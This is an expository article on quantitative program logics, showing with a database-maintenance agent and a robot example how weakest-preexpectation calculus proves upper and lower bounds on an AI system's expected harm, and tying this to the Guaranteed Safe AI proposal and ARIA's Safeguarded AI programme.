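# Quantitative program logics for specifying bounds on expected harm

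## Actions, harm and programs that make random choices

A program logic is a set of rules for proving statements about what a computer program does by reasoning from its text instead of running it. The classical program logics, which go back to Robert Floyd and Tony Hoare in the late 1960s, are rules for proving statements that hold for every run, for instance that a sorting program always returns its list in order. Quantitative program logics extend the idea to programs that make random choices, with rules for proving statements about averages, such as "the program damages at most 0.03 records on average".

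These logics matter to AI safety because a program can describe both an AI system and the environment it acts on. If one of the program's variables measures harm, a proof can show how much harm the modeled system does on average. The usefulness of that result depends on how closely the program matches the real system and whether the variable measures the right thing.

### States and Hoare triples

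A state is the value of every program variable at one moment. For a program with two variables, "x = 4 and y = 1" is a state. Formally, a state is a function σ that assigns each variable x a value σ(x). A state can include part of the environment, because variables can represent things outside the computer. For example, a program that simulates a warehouse may have a variable for the position of each shelf.

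The thesis chapter *Weakest Precondition Reasoning* introduces the subject with a small language that Edsger Dijkstra designed in the 1970s. It has a statement that does nothing (`skip`), one that freezes the program, assignments such as `x := 5`, sequences of statements, `if` and `while`. That is enough to express any computation. The following program is an example from the chapter, without a final `skip`:

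```
if (y > 0) { x := 5 } else { x := 2 };
y := x - 3
```

If y starts at 1, the program sets x to 5 and then y to 2. If y starts at 0, it sets x to 2 and y to −1.

A Hoare-style specification, or Hoare triple, consists of a precondition, a program and a postcondition. The two conditions are yes-or-no properties of states. The triple is valid if every run that starts in a state satisfying the precondition stops in a state satisfying the postcondition. For the program above, the precondition "y > 0" and the postcondition "y² > 2" make a valid triple, since y ends as 2 and its square is 4. The triple carries no information about runs that start with y at or below zero. (In those runs y ends as −1, so the postcondition fails, but the triple would be just as valid if it held.)

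This reading of a triple, which requires the program to stop, is called "total correctness". Under a weaker reading, "partial correctness", the postcondition only has to hold if the program stops. The difference can be serious for safety, because a program that runs forever then satisfies every postcondition, including "no harm", whatever it damages while running.

### Random choices and expected values

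To get a probabilistic program, add one more statement to the language. The statement `{ C1 } [p] { C2 }` runs C1 with probability p and C2 with probability 1 − p. A starting state no longer settles where the program ends up. It settles a probability distribution over final states. For example, this program ends with x = 3 in one run out of ten and with x = 0 in the others:

```
x := 0;
{ x := x + 3 } [0.1] { skip }
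```

The expected value of x at the end is the average of its possible values, each weighted by its probability, which here is 0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 0 = 0.3. The average of x over many independent runs approaches 0.3, although no single run ends with that value. When a program has infinitely many possible final states, the sum has infinitely many terms and can be infinite even though every run ends with a finite value.

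### The maintenance agent

Suppose a software agent has a maintenance job to do on a database. It makes an attempt, checks whether the job is done, and tries again if not. Each attempt carries a small risk of damaging one record. The whole situation fits in seven lines:

```
1  harm := 0;
2  done := 0;
3  while (done = 0) {
4      method := a;
5      { harm := harm + 1 } [p(method)] { skip };
6      { done := 1 } [q(method)] { skip }
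7  }
```

Lines 1 and 2 start the program with no damaged records and the job unfinished. Line 3 repeats the lines below it while the job is unfinished. In line 4, the agent chooses a method for its next attempt. Line 5 adds one damaged record with probability p, and line 6 marks the job as done with probability q. Both probabilities depend on the chosen method. The random choices in lines 5 and 6 are independent of each other and of all earlier attempts, so a single attempt can both damage a record and finish the job.

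The policy is the part of the program that chooses the AI system's actions. Here that means line 4, along with the rule in line 3 to keep trying. The world model is the part that describes how the environment responds, which is lines 5 and 6. Three policies differ only in the method they pick:

| Policy | Line 4 | Damage per attempt (p) | Finish per attempt (q) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | `method := a` | 0.02 | 0.8 |
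| B | `method := b` | 0.005 | 0.8 |
| C | `method := c` | 0.005 | 0.5 |

Each of these policies always picks the same method, so one can delete line 4 and write the two numbers directly into lines 5 and 6. Keeping line 4 makes it easy to represent other policies without changing the world model. For example, an agent that tosses a coin between methods a and b needs only a random choice in line 4.

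The last component is a harm function, which assigns each state a non-negative number, the amount of harm in it. The simplest choice is the value of the variable `harm`, which counts damaged records. If it matters only whether any harm occurred, the function can be 1 when `harm` is above zero and 0 otherwise. It could also weight each damaged record by what it costs to restore. The logic gives no reason to prefer one of these functions, so whoever writes the specification has to choose one and justify the choice.

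In one possible run, the agent damages nothing in the first attempt but leaves the job unfinished, then damages a record and finishes the job in the second. The final state has harm = 1 and done = 1. This run has probability (0.98 × 0.2) × (0.02 × 0.8), or about 0.0031, under policy A, about 0.0008 under policy B, and about 0.0012 under policy C. Many other runs also end with exactly one damaged record, because the damage can happen in any attempt. The agent may also need any number of attempts to finish, so listing the runs one at a time would never end.

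The table is also not enough to compare all the policies. B is no worse than A, since it finishes just as often per attempt and does damage less often. C has the same risk per attempt as B but tends to need more attempts, so it runs that risk more times. Whether C still does less harm than A depends on how the risks add up over the loop, which the individual lines do not show.

### What a yes-or-no postcondition leaves out

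In a Hoare triple for the maintenance agent, the postcondition "harm = 0" fails for all three policies, because each of them can damage a record on the first attempt. The weaker postcondition "harm ≤ 10" also fails, because the agent may need eleven attempts and damage a record in every one. Any larger limit fails too, because a longer run of this kind can exceed it. The postcondition "harm ≥ 0" holds whenever the program stops, but it rules out nothing.

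Whether a yes-or-no postcondition holds depends only on which final states are possible, not on how likely each one is. All three policies can end with any number of damaged records, including zero. Any postcondition about `harm` and `done` therefore holds for A exactly when it holds for B, even though A damages records four times as often per attempt.

A classical triple for total correctness requires every possible run to stop. The agent could fail at every attempt and never stop, so it satisfies no postcondition at all. Yet the program stops with probability 1, a property known as almost-sure termination, because the probability that the job is still unfinished shrinks toward zero as the attempts go on. After five attempts, this probability is 0.2⁵, or 0.00032, under A and B, and 0.5⁵, about 0.03, under C.

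An engineer could cap the loop at five attempts. Then every run stops and "harm ≤ 5" is a valid postcondition, again for all three policies. A worst-case bound is sometimes what one needs, but it poorly describes an agent that damages nothing in most of its runs. It does not imply that harm is rare or small on average.

The quantitative version of a Hoare triple keeps the same form but replaces the yes-or-no postcondition with a number-valued function of the final state. For the maintenance agent, the triple means that if the program starts with `done = 0` and `harm = 0`, the expected value of `harm` at the end is at most c. Calculating backwards from the last line of the program gives the smallest c for which this is true. A requirement can also relate two policies, for example that replacing B with A adds at most a given amount of expected harm.

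### Guaranteed safe AI

Much of the demand for specifications like these comes from a 2024 position paper with seventeen authors, among them Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, proposed that developers of high-risk AI systems should have to supply a quantitative safety guarantee. Such a guarantee has three components:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings;
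- a safety specification, which states which effects are acceptable;
- a verifier, which produces a certificate, one that others can check, that the system meets the specification relative to the world model.

Their argument is based on the limits of testing. Testers can find failures, but they cannot show how many they missed. ChatGPT went through months of evaluation, but users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release. Test results also apply only to conditions that resemble the test. If a self-driving car covers a million miles without intervention, one may conclude that it probably fails less than once in a million miles, but that could stop being true once other drivers get used to such cars and drive more aggressively around them.

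The paper's formal definitions are more general than the maintenance agent requires. A policy takes the full history of observations and actions and returns a probability distribution over the next action. A world model takes a state and an action and returns a *set* of distributions over what happens next. For the maintenance agent, this set has only one member. Larger sets are for things to which nobody can assign a justified probability, such as how a particular person will behave. The guarantee has to hold for every distribution in the set.

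Dalrymple and colleagues describe probabilistic programs as a promising way to write world models. Engineers can write them by hand where the environment is well understood, as they have for aircraft controllers. For messier environments, the paper suggests that language models could write them, though the main difficulty would be making the programs predict accurately. It also ranks verifiers on a scale from 0 to 10. Ad hoc testing is level 1, a proven upper limit on the probability of failure is level 9, and level 10 also requires the proof to be short enough for people to read. If a quantitative program logic is used to prove an upper limit on the probability that the maintenance agent damages any record, the proof would belong at level 9 or above.

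The paper defines an event as harmful if it leads to an outcome worse than some default and a different event would have led to a better one. This is much subtler than a counter in a loop, which adds up damage without comparing it with alternatives. Dalrymple and colleagues call the definition a starting point and admit that it would be hard to apply in a complex world model. They also exclude specifications that score the world without any upper limit because, they argue, it must be possible to satisfy a specification completely, so that no pressure remains to optimize further. The count of damaged records in the program above has no upper limit, but requiring the average to stay below 0.03 still seems to respect the reason for the rule, since a policy either meets that requirement or does not.

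David Dalrymple pursued the same idea as director of Safeguarded AI, a £59 million program at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). In April 2025, nine teams were working on quantitative guarantees for applications, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025). In November 2025, Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that ARIA had stopped the machine learning strand because general-purpose models were improving so fast that he expected them to gain many of the needed abilities anyway. His successor, Nora Ammann, wrote in the revised program thesis (Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, May 2026) that timely international agreement to deploy powerful AI only behind verified "gatekeepers" had become less likely. ARIA moved the £18 million set aside for machine learning to verification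 tools and shifted the applications work to cybersecurity, where ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page lists eight new projects sharing £22 million. Ammann still gives an upper bound on the probability of harm, relative to doing nothing, as an example of what the tools should express. The theory projects listed in ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* include one on quantitative logic for verified machine learning and one on quantitative analysis of probabilistic programs. The program is due to end in late 2027.

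## Computing expected harm backwards through a program

Simulating the maintenance agent many times would estimate each policy's expected harm. To get the exact value, one can start with the harm function at the end of the program and work backwards, line by line, until the formula depends only on the starting state.

### From preconditions to preexpectations

Edsger Dijkstra introduced this method in 1975 for programs without random choices. His rules take a program and a postcondition and calculate the weakest precondition, which describes every starting state from which the program is certain to stop in a state that satisfies the postcondition. Each kind of statement has its own rule, so the calculation follows the program text and can treat a long program piece by piece.

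In the 1980s, Dexter Kozen extended the method to probabilistic programs by replacing the conditions with number-valued functions. The postcondition becomes a function of the final state, and the weakest precondition becomes the expected value of that function. Kaminski (2019) summarizes this correspondence in a table in *Advanced Weakest Precondition Calculi for Probabilistic Programs*. Dijkstra's language also had choices with no stated probabilities, which Kozen left out. Annabelle McIver and Carroll Morgan brought them back and studied how loop invariants carry over to probabilistic programs.

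McIver and Morgan also supplied the vocabulary. In current usage, an expectation is any function that gives each state a non-negative number or infinity. The postexpectation is the expectation whose average value at the end of the program we want to know, such as `harm`. For a program C and a postexpectation f, the weakest preexpectation wp(C, f) is the function that gives each starting state the expected value of f after C has run. Runs that never stop add nothing to this expected value, even if they do damage along the way.

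Hark, Kaminski and colleagues (2020) point out in *Aiming Low Is Harder* that the word "expectation" is a little misleading, because an expectation is not an expected value. McIver and Morgan worked almost exclusively with expectations that stay below some constant. The number of damaged records has no such limit, so analysing the maintenance agent requires the more general version that Hark and colleagues use.

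### A rule for each statement

The whole calculus fits in one table. Square brackets around a condition turn it into a number: [φ] is 1 in states where φ holds and 0 in all others. (The [p] in a probabilistic choice is still a probability.)

| Statement | Weakest preexpectation of f |
|---|---|
| `skip` | f |
| `x := e` | f with e in place of x |
| `C1; C2` | wp(C1, wp(C2, f)) |
| `{ C1 } [p] { C2 }` | p · wp(C1, f) + (1 − p) · wp(C2, f) |
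| `if (φ) { C1 } else { C2 }` | [φ] · wp(C1, f) + [not φ] · wp(C2, f) |
| `while (φ) { C }` | the least X with X = [not φ] · f + [φ] · wp(C, X) |

The assignment rule is a substitution. After `x := x + 3`, the final value of x is x + 3 in terms of the starting state. The rule for a probabilistic choice weights the results of the two branches by their probabilities. In the rule for `if`, the brackets select the branch that runs.

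The backward order comes from the rule for sequences. The postexpectation refers to the state after C2, so the calculation starts with C2. The result is an expectation about the state between C1 and C2, which becomes the postexpectation for C1. *Scalable Probabilistic Program Verification via Typed Extended Decision Diagrams* (2026) uses rules of the same form for sequences and probabilistic choices.

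Take the earlier program with one random choice:

```
x := 0;
{ x := x + 3 } [0.1] { skip }
```

The postexpectation is x. The second line turns it into 0.1 · (x + 3) + 0.9 · x, which simplifies to x + 0.3. The first line then replaces x with 0, which gives 0.3, the same expected value as before. The intermediate result x + 0.3 also gives the expected final value for any value of x before the second line.

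Dijkstra's calculus is the special case in which every expectation takes only the values 0 and 1. Consider the earlier program without random choices:

```
if (y > 0) { x := 5 } else { x := 2 };
y := x - 3
```

The postcondition "y² > 2" becomes the postexpectation [y² > 2]. Working backwards through the last line turns this into [(x − 3)² > 2]. In the first branch, x is 5, so the value is [4 > 2], which is 1. In the second, x is 2, so the value is [1 > 2], which is 0. The rule for `if` gives [y > 0] · 1 + [y ≤ 0] · 0, which simplifies to [y > 0]. This is the precondition of the earlier Hoare triple, and the calculation shows that it is the weakest one possible.

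When a program C makes random choices, wp(C, [F]) can also take values between 0 and 1. It is the probability that C stops in a state where the condition F holds.

### Loops

A loop `while (φ) { C }` does nothing if φ is false. Otherwise it runs C once and then starts again. Its weakest preexpectation X must therefore satisfy

X = [not φ] · f + [φ] · wp(C, X).

Φ(X) denotes the right-hand side. If X is a guess at the expected value, Φ(X) is the value from making at most one pass through the loop and using X for whatever follows that pass. A solution of X = Φ(X) is a fixed point of Φ.

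Φ can have many fixed points. For the loop `while (true) { skip }`, Φ(X) = X, so every expectation is a fixed point. The loop never stops, so the correct value is 0, the least fixed point.

Applying Φ repeatedly, starting from the constant function 0, gives successive approximations to the least fixed point. Each application includes runs that need one more pass and still counts all longer runs as 0. Under policy A, runs that finish in one attempt contribute 0.8 × 0.02 = 0.016 to the expected harm. Runs with up to two attempts contribute 0.0224, and runs with up to five contribute 0.02496. These values increase toward the expected harm but never reach it. Because each value is only a lower bound, no number of steps can establish a requirement such as "at most 0.03".

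### Upper bounds from a single pass

To prove an upper bound on the loop's weakest preexpectation, we guess an expectation I, called the loop invariant, and check that Φ(I) ≤ I in every state. This inequality means that a pass through the loop does not raise I on average, and that I is at least f in states where the loop has ended. If it holds, I is an upper bound.

The proof relies on the fact that a larger postexpectation never leads to a smaller preexpectation, because the rules only substitute, add and multiply by non-negative numbers. Expectations are never negative, so 0 ≤ I. Applying Φ to both sides gives Φ(0) ≤ Φ(I), and the check gives Φ(I) ≤ I, so Φ(0) ≤ I. Applying Φ again gives Φ(Φ(0)) ≤ Φ(I) ≤ I, and so on. Every member of the sequence that starts at 0 is therefore at most I, and so is the sequence's limit, which is the weakest preexpectation.

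This rule is called Park induction, after a 1969 paper by David Park, and Kozen had a version for probabilistic programs by 1983. It also works when repeated application of Φ may not reach the least fixed point in the usual limit, as with the programs in *Quantitative Separation Logic* (2018). There the rule follows from the Knaster-Tarski theorem, which states that the least fixed point is the smallest of all functions that pass the check.

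The rule is useful in practice because one application of Φ replaces an endless series. *Programming and Reasoning in Partially Observable Probabilistic Environments* (2025) uses the rule for a program that keeps treating a patient while the estimated probability of illness is above a threshold. The quantity of interest is the probability of releasing a patient who is still sick.

### The expected harm of policy A

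Under policy A, each pass through the maintenance agent's loop runs these lines of its program:

```
4      method := a;
5      { harm := harm + 1 } [p(method)] { skip };
6      { done := 1 } [q(method)] { skip }
```

The postexpectation is `harm`. As the invariant, take the harm so far, plus 0.025 if the job is not done:

I = harm + 0.025 · [done = 0]

Working upwards from the end of the loop body gives these expectations:

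| Point in the program | Expectation |
|---|---|
| After line 6 | harm + 0.025 · [done = 0] |
| Before line 6 | harm + 0.025 · (1 − q(method)) · [done = 0] |
| Before line 5 | harm + p(method) + 0.025 · (1 − q(method)) · [done = 0] |
| Before line 4 | harm + 0.02 + 0.005 · [done = 0] |

Line 6 removes a fraction q of the extra 0.025, and line 5 adds p. Line 4 sets the method, so p = 0.02 and 1 − q = 0.2.

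The agent enters the loop body only if done = 0, and in those states the last row of the table equals harm + 0.025. If done = 1, the loop is over and the value is harm. Both values agree with I, so Φ(I) = I and the invariant passes the check. The calculation then moves back through the program's first two lines. Line 2 sets `done` to 0, which turns I into harm + 0.025. Line 1 sets `harm` to 0, which leaves 0.025. Under policy A, the agent therefore damages at most 0.025 records per job on average, or one record in 40 jobs.

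The number 0.025 comes from trying an invariant of the form harm + c · [done = 0] with an unknown c. It passes the check if 0.02 + 0.2c ≤ c, which holds for every c ≥ 0.025. Choosing c = 0.03 would also have worked, and it is enough for the requirement "at most 0.03". Kaminski notes that applying Φ to such a bound again can tighten it. Here, doing so repeatedly lowers 0.03 to 0.026, then to 0.0252, and so on toward 0.025. For more complicated loops, finding the right form is the hard part, although tools can sometimes do it.

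For the other policies, the same calculation gives c = p/q, so the bound is 0.00625 for policy B and 0.01 for policy C. C needs two attempts on average, compared with 1.25 for A, but its risk per attempt is low enough that its bound is still lower than A's.

An invariant can also be a true upper bound and fail the check. Suppose we add 1,000 to I in the states where harm = 1 and the job is unfinished. The new function is still at least as large as the true expected harm everywhere. But from the starting state the agent reaches one of the altered states with probability 0.02 × 0.2 = 0.004, so a pass raises the function's average value from 0.025 to 4.025. A failed check therefore shows only that this invariant can't be used to prove a bound.

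### The probability of any damage

Changing the postexpectation to [harm > 0] gives the probability that the agent damages at least one record. The invariant is now 1 if harm > 0, 0 if harm = 0 and the job is done, and some number r if harm = 0 and the job is unfinished.

From such an unfinished state, the next attempt damages a record with probability 0.02. With probability 0.98 × 0.2 = 0.196, it neither damages a record nor finishes the job, and the agent is back in the same state. The check therefore requires 0.02 + 0.196r ≤ r. The smallest solution is r = 0.02/0.804, or about 0.0249. This is slightly less than the expected harm, because a run that damages two records counts twice toward the expected harm but only once toward r.

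Expected harm also bounds the probability of worse outcomes. Kaminski proves Markov's inequality within the calculus, which states that the probability that harm reaches a level k is at most the expected harm divided by k. The probability of two or more damaged records is therefore at most 0.025/2 = 0.0125. The true probability is about 0.00012, so the bound is loose, but it requires no further analysis of the program.

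Changing the postexpectation can reverse the ranking of two policies. *Multiobjective Preexpectation Reasoning for Probabilistic Programs* (Verscht, Mertens and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot heading for a goal that can move one step at a time with a 5% risk of breaking down, or two steps with a 30% risk. The best policy for reaching the goal is to move slowly until it is at most two steps away and then take the fast move. From five steps away, this policy succeeds with probability 0.95³, about 0.86, compared with 0.81 for always moving slowly.

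However, the program updates the robot's position before it determines whether the robot breaks down, so a robot that breaks down on its final move still counts as having reached the goal. If the postexpectation is 1 for a broken robot and 0 otherwise, the supposedly best policy has an expected value of 0.40 and the slow one has 0.23.

### Why the reversed rule fails

An upper bound on expected harm can be correct but far above the actual value. The gap between it and a lower bound limits how much too high it can be, and if the two are equal, the value is exact. A lower bound can also refute a claim. For example, if a developer claimed that policy A damages at most 0.02 records on average, the claim would be false because the runs with one or two attempts alone contribute 0.0224. Upper bounds alone are not enough to rank two policies, because the smaller bound may result from a tighter proof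 rather than lower expected harm.

Counting the runs up to some number of passes always gives a valid lower bound, but a tighter bound takes more passes. A rule that needs only one pass, like Park induction, would be better. Reversing the inequality in Park induction does not give such a rule, because I ≤ Φ(I) does not imply that I is a lower bound.

For a counterexample, add a variable n to the agent's program that starts at 0 and goes up by 1 with each attempt. Then try the function

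J = harm + [done = 0] · (0.025 + 5ⁿ).

An attempt leaves the job unfinished with probability 0.2 and raises n by 1. On average, the last term therefore becomes 0.2 × 5ⁿ⁺¹, which equals 5ⁿ. So Φ(J) = J, and J passes the reversed check. At the start of the loop J is 1.025, so the rule would wrongly imply that policy A damages at least 1.025 records per job. With 1,000 · 5ⁿ in place of 5ⁿ, the false bound would exceed 1,000. Hark and colleagues give a counterexample of the same kind, a coin-flipping loop with a term 2ᵏ.

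After n attempts, the job is still unfinished with probability 0.2ⁿ, and the extra term is then 5ⁿ. The term therefore adds exactly 1 to the average at every stage, but only through runs that have not stopped. The probability of those runs shrinks to 0, and no run ever ends with the extra harm. Hark and colleagues use Fatou's lemma to explain why upper and lower bounds differ. By this lemma, part of the average of non-negative random quantities can vanish in the limit, but nothing can be added to it. Such a loss can make a lower bound false, but an upper bound stays true.

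A computer can list the lower bounds on an expected value one after another, but Kaminski proves that it can't do this for upper bounds. Upper bounds still have the simpler proof rule, which he finds seemingly paradoxical.

### Conditions for a valid lower bound

A lower bound on a probability is easy to get if the loop stops with probability 1. The probability that policy A damages something and the probability that it damages nothing then add up to 1. Subtracting the invariant for [harm > 0] from 1 gives an invariant for [harm = 0], and Park induction shows that the probability of no damage is at most about 0.9751. The probability of damage is therefore at least about 0.0249, which matches the upper bound. This method does not work for the count `harm`, because there is no largest count to subtract it from. It also fails for loops that may run forever, because the two probabilities can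 then add up to less than 1.

In his 2019 thesis, Kaminski described a one-pass rule for lower bounds as a major open problem. Hark and colleagues published a partial answer the following year. They assume that the loop body itself stops with probability 1 and that f and I are finite in every state. The reversed check is then valid under any one of these conditions:

- For each starting state there is a maximum number of passes, and I stays finite however often one applies Φ to it.
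- The expected number of passes is finite, I equals f in states where the loop has ended, Φ(I) is finite, and the average size of the change in I during one pass is at most some constant.
- Both f and I stay below a constant, and the loop stops with probability 1.

The conditions come from the optional stopping theorem in probability theory. If a random process never falls on average from one step to the next, the theorem gives conditions under which its average value at a random stopping time is at least its starting value.

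The second condition applies to the expected harm of policy A. The agent makes 1.25 attempts on average, and I equals `harm` once the job is done. In one pass, I changes by 0.025 if the agent finishes without damage, by 0.975 if it finishes with damage, by 1 if it damages a record without finishing, and otherwise not at all. The average change, weighted by probability, is 0.0392. So 0.025 is also a lower bound, and the expected harm of policy A is exactly 0.025. J fails the condition because it changes by about 1.6 × 5ⁿ in a pass, which exceeds any constant for large enough n.

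Kura, Unno and Tsukada (2025), in *Supermartingales for Unique Fixed Points*, a paper for the 2026 PLDI conference on programming languages, take a different route. The reversed check shows only that I lies below some fixed point. If there is just one, it is also the least and the check is valid. It is enough for the fixed point to be unique among functions that lie below a known upper bound U, where U passes Park's check and I ≤ U. To prove uniqueness, one looks for a finite function R with

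R ≥ U + Φ₀(R),

where Φ₀ is Φ with the postexpectation 0.

Repeatedly substituting this inequality into itself shows that the infinite sum U + Φ₀(U) + Φ₀(Φ₀(U)) + … is at most R. Since R is finite, the terms of the sum must shrink to 0. Kura and colleagues prove that applying Φ n times to U and n times to the constant 0 gives two results that differ by exactly Φ₀ applied n times to U. Every fixed point below U lies between those two results, and their difference shrinks to 0 as n grows, so there can be only one such fixed point.

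For policy A, U can be I itself. R can be 3 · `harm` + 1 while the job is unfinished and `harm` afterwards. In an unfinished state, the right-hand side of the inequality is then 2.4 · `harm` + 0.253, which is less than 3 · `harm` + 1. The function J is no longer a problem, because it does not lie below U.

This rule also covers loops that may never stop, which the three conditions above do not. In the paper's main example, a counter x goes down by 1 with probability 1/3 and up by 1 with probability 2/3 until it reaches 0. Suppose x measures how far a system is from an accident. The probability that the loop stops is then the probability that an accident ever happens, which is (1/2)ˣ when the counter starts at x. The constant function 1 passes the reversed check here, even though it wrongly implies that an accident is certain. Kura and colleagues prove the exact value with R = 18 · (2/3)ˣ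 for positive x. As far as they know, no earlier method could do this in a single proof.

Their rule does not give the exact value for every loop. If the counter goes up or down with equal probability, it reaches 0 with probability 1 but takes infinitely long on average, and no suitable R exists. For probabilities and other quantities that stay below a constant, one can still get arbitrarily close to the exact value by giving each pass a small extra chance of aborting, which can only lower the result, and proving the bound for the modified program.

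## Which safety requirements can be written as an expected value

The bounds proved so far have two forms. The first, wp(C, [F]) ≤ c, limits the probability of a catastrophe F, and the second, wp(C, harm) ≤ c, limits the expected final harm. Both depend only on the state in which a run ends. Requirements about harm during a run, harm after a warning, or the size of rare disasters are harder to write as expected values, and some cannot be written as the expected value of any single function.

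### Agents that never stop

Suppose an agent runs as a permanent service and damages a record with probability 0.02 in every step:

```
harm := 0;
while (true) {
    { harm := harm + 1 } [0.02] { skip }
}
```

No run of this program reaches a final state, so wp(C, harm) = 0. Park induction gives the same answer, because the invariant 0 passes the check. The agent therefore meets the requirement "expected final harm at most 0.03" while it damages one record in every 50 steps, forever. The problem is milder when a program stops in only some runs. If the maintenance agent under policy A hung after damaging its first record, its expected final harm would drop from 0.025 to 0, even though the damage would remain.

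One response is to treat endless runs as the worst case. McIver and Morgan also defined a weakest *liberal* preexpectation, wlp, for postexpectations that never exceed 1. As *A Deductive Verification Infrastructure for Probabilistic Programs (Extended Version)* (2023) explains, wlp(C, f) is the expected value of f plus the probability that C never stops. Under the requirement wlp(C, [F]) ≤ c, every endless run thus counts as a catastrophe. This is reasonable for a program that ought to finish but useless for a service meant to run forever, since even a harmless one gets the value 1.

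Schröer and Katoen (2026), in *Highly Incremental*, count harm at the moment it happens. They use a statement `reward a`, which adds the non-negative amount a to a running total. (Despite its name, it works equally well for harm.) Its rule is wp(`reward a`, f) = a + f. With the postexpectation 0, the weakest preexpectation is then the expected total over the whole run, whether or not the run ends. The service becomes:

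```
while (true) {
    { d := 1 } [0.02] { d := 0 };
    reward d
}
```

The loop's equation is now X = 0.02 + X. Starting from 0, the approximations are 0.02, 0.04, 0.06 and so on, so the least solution is infinity. For a program that stops with probability 1, counting harm in a variable and counting it with rewards give the same expected value, so the earlier result of 0.025 for policy A still holds.

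An infinite total is correct, but it does not help anyone compare two services. One that damages a record every 50 steps and one that does so every 50 million steps both get infinity. Schröer and Katoen handle such cases with a ghost variable, which is an extra variable that has no effect on what the program does. Here the ghost variable τ starts at 0 and goes up by 1 in every step:

| Quantity | Reward in each step | Expected value |
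|---|---|---|
| Total harm | d | infinite |
| Harm in the first 100 steps | [τ < 100] · d | 2 |
| Discounted harm, factor 0.99 | 0.99^τ · d | 2 |
| Probability of any damage in the first 100 steps | [τ < 100] · d, for the first damage only | 0.867 |

Dividing the harm in the first N steps by N and letting N grow gives the long-run average, 0.02 per step.

The discounted value is 0.02 · (1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + …) = 0.02/0.01 = 2. The function 2 · 0.99^τ is an invariant because one step contributes 0.02 · 0.99^τ and leaves 2 · 0.99^(τ+1), and these add up to 2 · 0.99^τ. The discounted value depends on when the clock τ advances. If the program executed the reward statement and increased τ only when it damaged a record, the value would be 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … = 100.

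Discounting also gives little weight to late disasters. A service that is certain to destroy 10,000 records at step 1,000, and does nothing else wrong, has a discounted harm of about 0.43, so by this measure it is safer than the service above. Discounting is common for rewards, which people often prefer to have sooner, but discounting harm needs a separate justification. If harm is instead counted over a fixed number of steps, it is at least obvious which harm is left out.

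### Harm given an observation

An operator may want a limit on the harm to expect once something has gone wrong. For an observation O about the final state, the conditional expected harm is

wp(C, [O] · harm) / wp(C, [O]).

Under policy A, the first attempt fails to finish the job with probability 0.2, which a counter of attempts can record. In those runs, the expected harm is 0.02 from the first attempt plus 0.025 from everything after it. The numerator is 0.2 × 0.045 = 0.009, and dividing by 0.2 gives a conditional expected harm of 0.045. An operator who sees the first attempt fail should expect nearly twice the usual harm.

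*Conditioning in Probabilistic Programming* (2015) makes observations part of the program through an `observe` statement, which discards the runs in which its condition is false. The calculus carries two expectations backwards through the program, applies each rule to both, and divides one by the other at the end.

An upper bound on the ratio needs an upper bound on the numerator and a *lower* bound on the denominator. The lower bound is harder to prove for loops, as the previous section explained, and a loose one can make the resulting limit much too high. If the observation has probability 0.001, a lower bound of 0.0001 makes the limit ten times higher than the exact probability would.

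Endless runs also complicate conditional expected harm. Suppose an agent tosses a fair coin, runs forever on heads, and damages one record and stops on tails. The original definition divides expected harm by wlp(C, 1), the probability that no observation fails, which includes endless runs. This program has no observation that could fail, so the result is 0.5/1 = 0.5. *Symbolic Quantitative Information Flow for Probabilistic Programs* (2024) divides by wp(C, 1) instead, which excludes endless runs. The result is then 0.5/0.5 = 1, the average harm among runs that stop. Anyone who states a conditional requirement for a program that may not stop has to choose between the two definitions.

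### Several harms at once

For a fixed policy, limits on two kinds of harm require two separate calculations, wp(C, h₁) ≤ c₁ and wp(C, h₂) ≤ c₂. A weighted sum such as h₁ + 5 · h₂ is a single postexpectation, but a limit on it allows more of one harm in exchange for less of the other. Neither approach shows how likely both harms are to occur in the same run, but the expected value of [h₁ > 0 and h₂ > 0] is that probability.

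If the policy is still open, two limits may each be achievable but not together. Verscht and colleagues developed a version of the calculus for this case. It starts from a list of postexpectations and calculates the set of all combinations of expected values that some policy can reach or approach. In their robot example, the robot also has a time budget, and each move uses one unit. From five steps away with five units of time, the best policies without coin flips are:

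| Policy | Probability of reaching the goal | Expected time left |
|---|---|---|
| Fast on the last move only | 0.857 | 1.29 |
| Fast on the first and last moves | 0.665 | 2.635 |
| Always fast | 0.49 | 2.81 |

Suppose the requirement is a probability of at least 0.7 and an average of at least 2 units of time left. No deterministic policy meets both limits. But if the robot follows the first policy with probability 0.4 and the second otherwise, it achieves a probability of about 0.74 and an average of about 2.1 units of time left. Each run still follows one of two policies that fail the requirement, so whether this is acceptable depends on why the limits were set.

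The time column is also flawed. A robot that makes three fast moves without breaking down has exactly 2 units left, but the average is higher, at 2.81, because it includes robots that broke down early and stopped using time.

### Harm minus benefit

A developer may want to bound the difference between harm and benefit, but that difference can be negative, and expectations in this calculus cannot. The restriction is useful because a quantity that takes both signs may have no expected value. Suppose a program tosses a fair coin until it comes up heads, counts the tails as n, and ends with the value (−2)ⁿ. Each n has probability 1/2ⁿ⁺¹, so the terms of the average are 1/2, −1/2, 1/2, −1/2 and so on, and their sum does not converge. McIver and Morgan used the function (−2)ⁿ to argue against allowing mixed signs.

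The usual way to calculate net harm is to compute expected harm and expected benefit separately and subtract, as wp(C, harm) − wp(C, benefit), which works unless both are infinite. If each damaged record counts as 10 units of harm and a finished job counts as 1 unit of benefit, policy A has a net harm of 0.25 − 1 = −0.75 per job. Proving an upper bound on net harm requires an upper bound on the harm and a lower bound on the benefit.

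Separating a quantity's positive and negative parts is awkward when its sign keeps changing inside a loop. *A Weakest Pre–Expectation Semantics for Mixed–Sign Expectations* (Kaminski and Katoen, 2017) gives an example in which each pass happens with probability 1/2, flips the sign of x and increases its absolute value by 1. The paper avoids the separation by pairing the signed function with a non-negative function that is at least as large as its absolute value, and carrying both backwards through the program. If the non-negative function has a finite expected value, the signed function's expected value is well defined. For the example loop, the expected final value of x is x/3 − 1/9 when x starts above zero.

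A limit on net harm has the same weakness as a weighted sum of harms, in that a large enough benefit makes any amount of harm acceptable. A separate limit on harm avoids this.

### Rare disasters

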